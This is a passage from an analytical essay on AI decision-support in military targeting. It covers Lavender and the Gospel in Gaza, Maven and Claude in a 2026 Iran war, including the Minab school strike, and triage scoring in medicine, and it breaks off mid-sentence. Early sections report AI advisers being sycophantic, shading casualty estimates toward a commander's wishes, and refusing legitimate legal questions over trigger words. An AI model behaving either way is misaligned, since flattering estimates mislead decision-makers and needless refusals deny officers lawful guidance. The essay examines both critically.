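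Suppose a commander would wrongly approve 10 of 100 proposed strikes. An adviser that judged the strikes independently might object to six of those ten, while one that always agreed with the commander would object to none. The second adviser would be worse than no adviser, because its agreement might make the commander more confident, and a record that two parties had reviewed each strike might make a later investigator less suspicious.

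Sycophancy could also affect an estimate. If a commander seemed impatient, a model might report three expected deaths instead of four. Investigators could discover this by comparing estimates with actual deaths. If the estimates were too low mainly for strikes that commanders had favored, sycophancy was probably the cause. But death counts cannot show whether a verdict of "not excessive" was sycophantic. The simplest precaution is to have the model produce its estimate before anyone tells it what the commander wants.

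### Legal questions for military chatbots

Defense staff can already put legal questions to chatbots such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil and the Dutch military's DefGPT. Johns and colleagues' results suggest that good models can usually state the rules correctly. That would help an officer who has no lawyer nearby and has forgotten the duty to choose whichever of two similar targets puts civilians at less risk.

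But models sometimes refuse legitimate questions. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" could trigger refusals even in questions about following the rules. In Li and colleagues' tests, the three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused the scenarios set in the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. An officer could lose access to legal guidance because of where a war is being fought.

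It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when an officer asks whether four deaths would be excessive for a depot. It could answer yes or no, but the officer couldn't see how it weighed the deaths against the depot's military value. It could also ask when analysts last counted the residents, whether a smaller bomb would work, and why the strike has to happen at noon. Cohen's focus on process favors the second approach. People can check the answers to these questions, and the answers may reduce the expected deaths before anyone has to decide whether they are excessive.

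Testing the chatbot alone would not show whether officers use it that way. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue for testing the whole system, including the data, the display, the people, the chain of command and the speed of the work. They report that leading AI companies' standard safety tests don't cover international law or military decision support. A chatbot that asks three good questions may prevent deaths if an officer has an hour to answer them, but it may have no effect if the officer has twenty seconds.

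## Israeli targeting systems and pre-approved civilian deaths in Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. One Israeli intelligence officer says that early in the war he spent about twenty seconds checking each person whom software had marked for killing. According to press accounts, software supplied scores and casualty estimates, while commanders set a general limit on how many civilians a strike could kill. Supporters of facts-only systems recommend a similar division of work, so the case is an important test of their position.

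Most of the details come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Country News, The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for its own investigation, published in December 2024, including more than 25 who had helped choose and vet targets. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject many of the claims. Nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

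### What each system produced

| System | Reported output | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A score from 1 to 100 for each person | The score above which a person became a target |
| The Gospel | Buildings to attack | Whether to approve each one |
| "Where's Daddy?" | An alert when a marked person entered a place, often the family home | Whom to track |
| Residents estimate | The number of people still in a building | How many civilian deaths to permit |

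Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that developers trained it, or a closely related tool, on people the military already suspected and on a larger population whose status nobody had confirmed. The program looked for people who resembled the suspects, so a score of 80 might not mean an 80% chance that someone was a militant. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests possible signs, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones.

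At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked "at a lower threshold". According to Rudner, the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If B. is right, it depended partly on the demand for targets, which doesn't change how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to +972's sources, the army then let officers rely on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. But the 90% figure applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. In a hypothetical example, a cut-off marks 20,000 people, of whom 18,000 (90%) are militants and 2,000 are not. If lowering it adds 10,000 people, of whom only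 60% are militants, the number of non-militants on the list triples to 6,000 and the list's accuracy falls to 80%.

Accuracy also depends on who counts as a militant. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the training data included civil defense workers. Whether an army may kill these workers is a legal question, and whoever labeled the data had partly answered it before Lavender produced a score.

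The Gospel recommended buildings as targets. Its output included the likely number of civilian casualties, according to media accounts cited in RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*. The IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between the program's recommendation and a human analyst's. Recommendations that pass an analyst's review go into a "target bank", The Jerusalem Post reports. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said the system produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had sometimes produced 50 in a year.

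Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, says the Gospel's targets included militants' family homes and "power targets", civilian buildings that the army attacked to make residents put pressure on Hamas. Lowering civilian morale does not count as military advantage under the law. The air force's chief of staff said every such attack had a legitimate military target. But a target file could truthfully link one floor of a tower to Hamas without showing that destroying the tower would bring much military advantage. None of the reports describes software that measured that advantage.

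A program estimated how many people were in a building by reducing its prewar number of residents by the share of the neighborhood that seemed to have left. If half the neighborhood seemed to have left, a house with ten prewar residents counted as having five. Officers described this method in a part of the +972 investigation that Green Social Thought republished. The Times also found that the military had replaced detailed surveillance with statistics on phone use, according to Israel Hayom (2024).

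The systems' input data was weak. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data on an Israeli military website. Its population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza matched a census about ten years old. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out that phones need electricity and a working network, which Gaza often lacked, and that people in wartime tend to crowd together. One of +972's sources described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

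Even with better phone data, the program would probably undercount the people in the houses that officers strike, because it applies a neighborhood average to each house. Suppose a neighborhood has ten houses of ten people each, and five of the families have left. The program would report five people per house, but each house actually holds either ten or none. If officers strike only when a suspected militant is at home, they will mostly strike houses whose families stayed, with ten people in each. The error would be smaller if militants often returned home alone.

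### The casualty limits and the time for review

| Target | +972 Magazine's sources | The New York Times, as other outlets reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | No civilian deaths for low-ranking militants | Zero to five per strike |
| Junior militants, early in the war | 15 or 20, and 5 for a time | Up to 20 |
| Senior commanders | More than 100 on several occasions | More than 100 on occasion |

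Mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters summary of the Times investigation. Senior commanders approved the strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians. The Times also reported that the military removed a daily limit on civilian risk and began to tighten its rules in November 2023. By comparison, an American general said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians in the campaign against Islamic State.

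The army reportedly authorized about 300 civilian deaths in an October 2023 attempt to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. This is the highest number of authorized deaths in +972's account. A resident recalled about 50 bodies on the first day of digging, which continued for five days.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and handled dozens a day. The strike had to pass the casualty limit, but he checked only that the target was male, because officers assumed that Hamas's military wing had no women. This check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else.

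### The military's account

In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said its directives require an analyst to verify independently that each target is lawful, and an individual assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm. The commander then judges proportionality using the information available before the strike. The IDF rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

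The military also says Hamas deliberately operates among civilians, which +972's sources partly confirmed. In a Washington Post report republished by NZ Herald, the IDF said its tools had reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. It told the Times that the rules of engagement had changed after October 7 but that its forces had acted lawfully. The IDF still publishes a paper on the two systems, IDF (2024), which it last updated in October 2026. In it, the IDF describes them as tools that support intelligence analysts and attributes to unidentified sources the claim that they select targets autonomously.

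+972's main allegation is that people approved the targets after almost no review, and denying autonomy does not answer it. The denial that AI predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. However, the lecture does not show how officers used such a tool after October 7, and he too stressed that people made the decisions.

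The accounts still conflict on whether analysts and commanders followed the directives. Both could be partly true if the written procedure required an individual assessment and hurried officers skipped it. Strike records could help settle this by showing how long each review took and what reasons the commander gave.

### How the numbers could combine in a strike

An invented example shows how the reported steps fit together. A man scores above Lavender's cut-off. An officer hears a male voice on the man's phone and approves him as a target. At 8 p.m. a tracking program sends an alert that he has entered his family's building, where 24 civilians lived before the war. Half the neighborhood has left, so the program estimates that 12 remain. This is below the limit of 15 civilian deaths, so the air force bombs the building at 3 a.m.

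In fact, none of the 24 has left, and six displaced relatives have joined them. If there is a 90% chance that the man is a militant and an independent 70% chance that he is still there at 3 a.m., the chance of hitting a militant is 63% (0.9 × 0.7). If the bomb killed all 30 civilians in the building, strikes like this would kill about 48 civilians for each militant hit (30 ÷ 0.63), four times the 12 that the figures on the screen suggested.

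The delay in the example is realistic. One of +972's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family before the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the bombed building.

### Did the limit replace the judgment?

The limit of 20 could have worked like the American cut-off value and determined only who had to approve a strike. The description of mid-ranking officers' authority fits that reading. Under it, an officer would still have had to decide whether 12 civilian deaths were excessive for a strike on a particular man. The IDF says its commanders made such assessments, but +972's sources say nobody made them for individual strikes on junior militants. An officer called A. said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

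Setting limits by rank involves some weighing, but it treats all targets of the same rank alike. A driver and the leader of a rocket crew might both be junior militants, although killing the crew leader could save many more lives. Zając's proposed "price tags" for tanks would at least vary by sector and expire after a few days.

A limit also gives officers no reason to reduce harm that already falls below it. Suppose striking a man at home would kill 14 civilians and striking him on the road the next morning would kill two. A limit of 15 permits both strikes, but the duty to take precautions requires the second if it is feasible and offers a similar military advantage. According to +972's sources, the army preferred to strike men at home because they were easier to find there.

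A low limit could still protect people. B. said that in the first week officers attacked almost without considering collateral damage. When the army lowered the limit to five, he said, attacks became "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. The army removed much of that protection when it raised the limit again.

However, across 37,000 targets, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would permit 555,000 deaths, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. The army did not come close to that number, but a daily limit like the one the Times says it removed would have restricted the total directly.

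Later findings are consistent with a high limit. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports that an internal Israeli intelligence database implied that 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. Neither figure shows that any one strike was excessive, because the legal test depends on what the attacker expected. The 83% figure would also be too high if the database missed many of the militants who died.

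### The software, the limit and the pace

In the example, fixing any one of the three would probably have stopped the strike. An accurate count of 30 people would have exceeded the limit. With a limit of five, even the mistaken estimate of 12 would have been too high. If officers had taken time to check again at 3 a.m., they might have found that the man had gone.

If he really was a junior militant, at home with exactly 12 civilians, better software and a slower review would not have changed the outcome, because the limit allowed the strike. The people who set the limit and the commanders who treated it as sufficient were at fault if those deaths were excessive.

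The army also chose to work at this pace. In about a month, 100 officers working twelve hours a day could have spent an hour reviewing each of 37,000 names, and Kochavi said the army's targeting division had hundreds of staff. B. said superiors "really shouted" at officers to produce more targets. +972's sources said the army also saved time by no longer checking who had died in strikes on junior militants.

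B. defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument for using software to identify militants, but people in the same grieving army set the number of civilian deaths permitted, and some of +972's sources thought revenge had influenced that number.

The case therefore shows that the facts-only position is too weak if it only requires people to supply the values, though it does not refute the position. Commanders did supply the values here, but they did so by applying one number of acceptable civilian deaths to thousands of strikes. The outputs were also not purely factual. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that a system can shape legal judgments even if it never formally classifies anyone, because its design reflects assumptions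 about who is a threat. On this view, Lavender's influence could be harmful even if it is called a database.

A better final check is also not enough. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) argues that armies must take precautions at every stage, including when they decide which groups are lawful targets and which features a program will use to recognize their members. He uses the +972 report as an illustration without assuming that it is accurate. A twenty-second final check can't correct a mistake people made when they labeled the training data.

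### What a machine verdict would have changed

A model added to judge whether harm was excessive would have approved the same strikes if it had used the IDF's standing limit. Its verdicts might also have made the process look more careful, because every file would have contained what appeared to be an individual assessment.

A model that assessed each target separately might have rejected 12 civilian deaths for a driver and accepted them for the leader of a rocket crew, which would have been closer to what the law requires. But commanders who could raise the limit from five to 20 could also have changed the model's weights, unless someone outside the chain of command controlled them. And if the model had received an estimate of 12 deaths for a strike that would kill 30, it would have assessed the strike using the lower number.

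More complete facts might have helped as much as a verdict. The screen could have shown the officer that the man's last known location was seven hours old, that the figure of 12 was a neighborhood average, and that as many as 30 people might be inside. An officer with time to read this would have had good reason to check the building again.

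## The Maven system and Claude in the 2026 war on Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. It covers more of the targeting work than the Israeli programs did, because staff can use it to follow a target from the first satellite picture to the order to strike. Maven helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and American missiles hit a primary school that day.

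### From data feed to strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is a detailed public description of the system, based partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the software. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The Smart System is the project's main platform and reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

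A strike on a newly detected target can go through these steps:

1. The platform puts satellite pictures, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. One command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision programs, which recognize objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels.
3. The user picks a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it.
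4. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Language models let staff ask the system questions in ordinary English. They can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. When the war began, these functions ran on Claude, a model made by Anthropic.

| Function | What the user sees | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around a possible missile launcher | Estimate, or a flag if the box appears only above a set level of confidence |
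| Target management | A list of targets | Estimate if the list only describes them, recommendation if it ranks them |
| Strike options | Available forces in ranked order | Recommendation |
| Language-model assistant | A summary of intelligence documents | Estimate |
| Language-model assistant | A proposed course of action | Recommendation |

None of these functions gives a verdict, but the ranking of strike options can still affect how many civilians die. CSIS gives time to strike, distance and fuel as examples of what users compare. Suppose a jet with a large bomb is six minutes away and a drone with a small missile is fifteen minutes away. A ranking by speed does not account for civilian deaths, so it puts the jet first even if the bomb would kill four civilians and the missile only one. An officer may notice the problem, because the platform can also show where civilians are.

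### Reports that software judged targets and the law

News organizations have reported that the system exercised more judgment in Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

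A ranking of targets by importance is a recommendation, and it matters more for proportionality than a ranking of aircraft does. Collateral damage estimates cover only the harm. But an officer who sees "4 expected deaths" next to "priority 12 of 900" gets both sides of the proportionality comparison from the software, even if nobody has asked it whether four deaths would be excessive.

The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, which is the claim most relevant to whether machines are making legal judgments. The Decoder repeats this without naming an official, a document or an example that supports it. CSIS, which reviewed Palantir's documents, describes no such function. The closest function it describes is a policy library that staff can search with a language model to help them decide which intelligence they may share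 with allies.

"Legal grounds" could also mean anything from a flag that a building is on a list of protected sites to a judgment that four deaths would not be excessive. The public evidence doesn't show that Maven produced such judgments.

Descriptions of Claude's role conflict too. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents quickly. Other accounts say that Claude is inside Maven and that Maven proposes targets, but they don't specify which part of the software does this. Computer vision or an ordinary ranking formula could propose targets without a language model.

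Even the smallest of these roles could affect a strike. If Claude condensed a long target file into one paragraph and left out a line about a school, the officer reading the summary might never learn that children were there.

### How much time 1,000 targets leave for review

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It also reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army team of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

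The more reviewers shared the work, the longer each could spend on a target. The table assumes that each reviewer works 12 of the 24 hours and that only one person reviews each target.

| Reviewers | Total working time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 hours | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 2,400 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24,000 hours | 24 hours |

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine every target, a team of 20 would have less than five minutes for each review. A single commander who approved all 1,000 strikes without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each.

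These figures leave out work done before the war, which may have been most of it. Albergotti reports that fixed sites such as military bases usually come from a target list the United States has compiled over decades and military lawyers scrutinize. Reviewers normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Two days of preparation by the same 20 people would add about 29 minutes per target. But staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Early review also can't establish who will be in a building on the morning of the strike.

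Software could have given people more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. If a target used to take 100 minutes and software now does all the collecting, an analyst could spend the whole 100 minutes studying one target, or three minutes on each of 33. Commanders decide which to ask for.

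CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality." The exercise results it cites support the claim about speed, but they don't include an error rate, so they don't show whether 20 people making as many decisions as 2,000 would also catch as many mistakes.

### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school on February 28, killing 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, The New York Times reported, while Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva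 said the strike had killed 150 students, according to Reuters (2026). In July there was still no complete public list of the dead (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

The school building had once been part of the base. People briefed on the military's investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the building a military target. Satellite images showed that a fence separating it from the base was built sometime between 2013 and 2016. They also showed new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink, and the school had a website.

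The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials, for the sake of "expediency," ignored repeated warnings to verify it again.

Accounts of AI's role have changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. He argued that AI could have prevented the strike by examining the satellite images more closely or searching the internet.

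In October, Bloomberg published a less favorable account, which EconoTimes summarized. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day because military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts at the Pentagon.

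The two accounts are partly compatible. People could have failed to update the record, and software could then have turned the bad record into a recommendation that other people trusted. If Bloomberg's sources are right, this was automation bias, and the bad record was not the only cause. But the sources are anonymous and the investigation is unpublished. It isn't known whether Claude handled any document about the school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. That is probably true, but we would still not know how carefully the person checked the recommendation.

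In March, the military preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the strike. President Trump said in the summer, "I don't think it was us." Members of Congress demanded the full findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

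### Wrong facts and the decision not to check them

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, which is a separate crime from causing excessive incidental harm. If the building had been what the records showed, planners might have expected few or no civilian deaths. With no expected deaths, Commanders A and B would both have approved the strike despite their different weights, and so would a model asked for a verdict. The Minab strike therefore doesn't show that people or software gave civilian lives too little weight in a proportionality judgment.

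It does show that an earlier stage involves a value judgment about how much checking is enough. Suppose 1% of the records for 1,000 targets are dangerously out of date, and checking a record takes half an hour. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or about two days for 20 people working 12-hour shifts. Somebody has to decide whether finding about ten wrong targets is worth a two-day delay, which might give the enemy time to move its missiles. Rudner's problem therefore applies even to the statement that a building is still part of a naval base.

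If CNN's sources are right, the platform did what supporters of facts-only systems want by flagging the information as old and leaving the next step to people, who chose to move quickly. A rule could have made that choice harder, for example by requiring a new image before anyone could approve a target with an expired record.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compares old and new pictures could detect a playground without judging how many deaths a naval base is worth, but it will help only if officers have to act on what it finds.

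### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether Maven makes attacks safer for civilians overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before American forces began using Maven's computer vision in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

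| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

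Maven may have contributed to the increases in both strikes and deaths per strike, since its purposes include finding more targets and attacking them faster. But the rules changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities," which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both numbers without AI.

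The March change also came nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" figures already include some strikes under the looser rules. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The public evidence that Maven improved precision is even weaker. A Palantir spokesperson told the investigators that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures in the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia,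 because developers first trained the models on drone footage from there. The figures are also weak evidence of how accurate current versions are.

Better detection can also lead to more harm. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle but did not identify the people inside.

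### The dispute over "any lawful use"

When the American military began the war, it was using Claude, a language model that the government had just banned. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a later renegotiation, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove both limits and permit "any lawful use," and Anthropic refused.

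The Pentagon then labeled the company a "Supply Chain Risk," a label that requires contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. According to The Decoder, the government announced the ban hours before the bombing began, and the military kept using Claude while it waited for a replacement.

By June 2026 Anthropic was challenging the designation in court, with mixed results. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, although CSIS found it unclear which of their models, if any, would run in Maven. The Pentagon has no plans to give up Maven itself. In March the deputy defense secretary wrote that it would become a "program of record," which gives it a lasting place in the defense budget.

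Neither of Anthropic's limits addressed advice on proportionality. Suppose an officer asks Claude whether four civilian deaths would be excessive for an ammunition depot, Claude says they would not, and the officer orders the strike. This involves no domestic surveillance, and the weapon is not fully autonomous because a person ordered the strike. The limit on autonomous weapons would not apply even if the officer approved every strike that Claude endorsed.

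The Pentagon's wording would also allow this use unless a law forbids it, and Jensen reads the law of war as not forbidding it. To keep its model out of these judgments, a company would need to add a clause barring the model from stating whether expected harm is excessive. That clause would still permit a ranked list of targets, which can include an unstated judgment about the value of lives.

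## Medical triage and organ allocation

Zając defended preset casualty limits by comparing them to the rules doctors prepare for triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals planned to ration ventilators using a score that predicted who would survive, and committees decided how much the prediction would affect each patient's priority. The UK allocates livers using a formula built around a committee's goal. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded triage software with adjustable values, so that one program can make the choices different medics would make.

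### Ventilator rationing in the pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals feared they would not have enough ventilators for all the patients who needed them. States and hospitals prepared rationing plans called crisis standards of care. The early plans mainly aimed to save the most lives and years of life, according to *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. Most used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems, including the lungs, kidneys and brain, from 0 to 4. A higher total predicts a higher risk of dying in the hospital.

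Committees then had to turn the scores into priorities. A widely used framework from the University of Pittsburgh gave patients 1 priority point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11 and 4 points for 12 or more. It added points for illnesses likely to shorten a patient's life. Patients with the fewest points came first, and younger patients had priority in a tie.

These rules contain value judgments that medical data cannot settle. Because of the added points, a patient with advanced heart disease could lose a ventilator to someone who was no more likely to survive COVID-19 but would probably live longer afterward. Patients with SOFA scores of 8 and 9 have similar prospects, but the framework ranked the patient with an 8 higher because the two scores fell in different bands. It treated scores of 9 and 11 as equal and used age to break the tie.

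The plans kept the score that predicted deaths separate from the rules for using it, much as supporters of facts-only systems would want. Critics could therefore check the score against actual deaths, and they found two large errors.

One error was to ignore age. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals, found that each additional decade of life raised the risk of death by the same amount as 2.6 extra SOFA points. Three decades therefore equal 7.8 points, so a 70-year-old with a SOFA score of 4 has about the same risk as a 40-year-old with a score of 11.8. A 40-year-old with a score of 11 is slightly more likely to survive than that 70-year-old, but a plan that used SOFA alone would put the 70-year-old two bands ahead.

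Adding age to the score made its predictions substantially better. It also meant that older patients would lose priority because of their age, which many people consider discrimination. A committee could use age only to predict who will survive, which researchers can test, or it could favor the young because they have lived fewer years, which is a view about fairness. An older patient who loses a ventilator may not care which reason the committee had, but the committee can accept the first and reject the second.

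The other error concerned race. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) examined 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients were less likely to die in the hospital than white patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk, and rationing plans that relied on it would have given them too low a priority. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 patients in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths among both Black and Hispanic patients.

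Suppose 100 white patients and 100 Black patients all have a SOFA score of 9, and 40 of the white patients and 32 of the Black patients die. If 32% of white patients with a score of 8 also die, the Black patients belong one band higher than the plan puts them.

Black patients might have higher SOFA scores because they are sicker or because the score overstates their risk of death. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at Yale New Haven's hospitals had greater odds of a score of 6 or more than white patients did, but that finding alone doesn't show whether the scores were too high. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* compared scores with deaths at another large hospital system. Black patients there also had higher scores, but they were not significantly more likely to die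 in the hospital.

The error could have affected who got a ventilator. When hospitals scored 498 intensive care patients in advance during a regional COVID-19 surge, Black patients were nearly twice as likely as all other patients to fall into the lowest priority group. The score that included age matched actual deaths better than SOFA alone among Black, Hispanic and white patients, although disparities remained.

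Disability groups objected to both the rules and the score. In April 2020, after a complaint to federal civil rights officials, Alabama withdrew an older plan that let hospitals deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. The SOFA score measures brain function with a scale that gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. Someone whose lifelong disability prevents speech may get only 1 of those 5 points, which adds 2 points to the SOFA score even if the person is fully alert. That could move the patient into a lower priority band because of a disability unrelated to surviving COVID-19.

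### Need, utility and benefit in the UK's liver scheme

Before 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to the local transplant center, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national ranking of patients for most livers from donors who had died of brain injury. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to centers, where doctors choose the recipient.

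The designers considered three goals. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that all three matter but that following each one would mean choosing a different person. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's presentation for the launch, reports simulations of each goal with data on 1,287 patients and 629 donors from 2013.

| Rule | Who gets the liver | Patients who died or became too ill | Expected patient-years |
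|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | Usually the sickest patient at the local center | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | The patient with the shortest expected survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | The patient with the longest expected survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | The patient whose expected survival would increase the most | 48 | 5,262 |

The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), traces the choice of allocation system to a working group set up in 2013. The group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, and it chose allocation by benefit. Once the transplant service had set these aims, simulations could largely determine which system to choose, but preferring them to other aims, such as equal waiting times or less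 suffering, was a value judgment.

In the simulations, allocating livers by benefit prevented no more deaths than allocating them by need, and it added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%. Almost all of the improvement over the old system came from giving livers to the patients who would otherwise die soonest.

### How the score works

When a liver becomes available, the software makes two forecasts for each suitable patient. One is a curve showing the chance that the patient will still be alive at each point in the next five years without a transplant. The other shows the same chances if the patient receives this particular liver. The area under each curve is the average time the patient can expect to live during those five years. The score is the difference:

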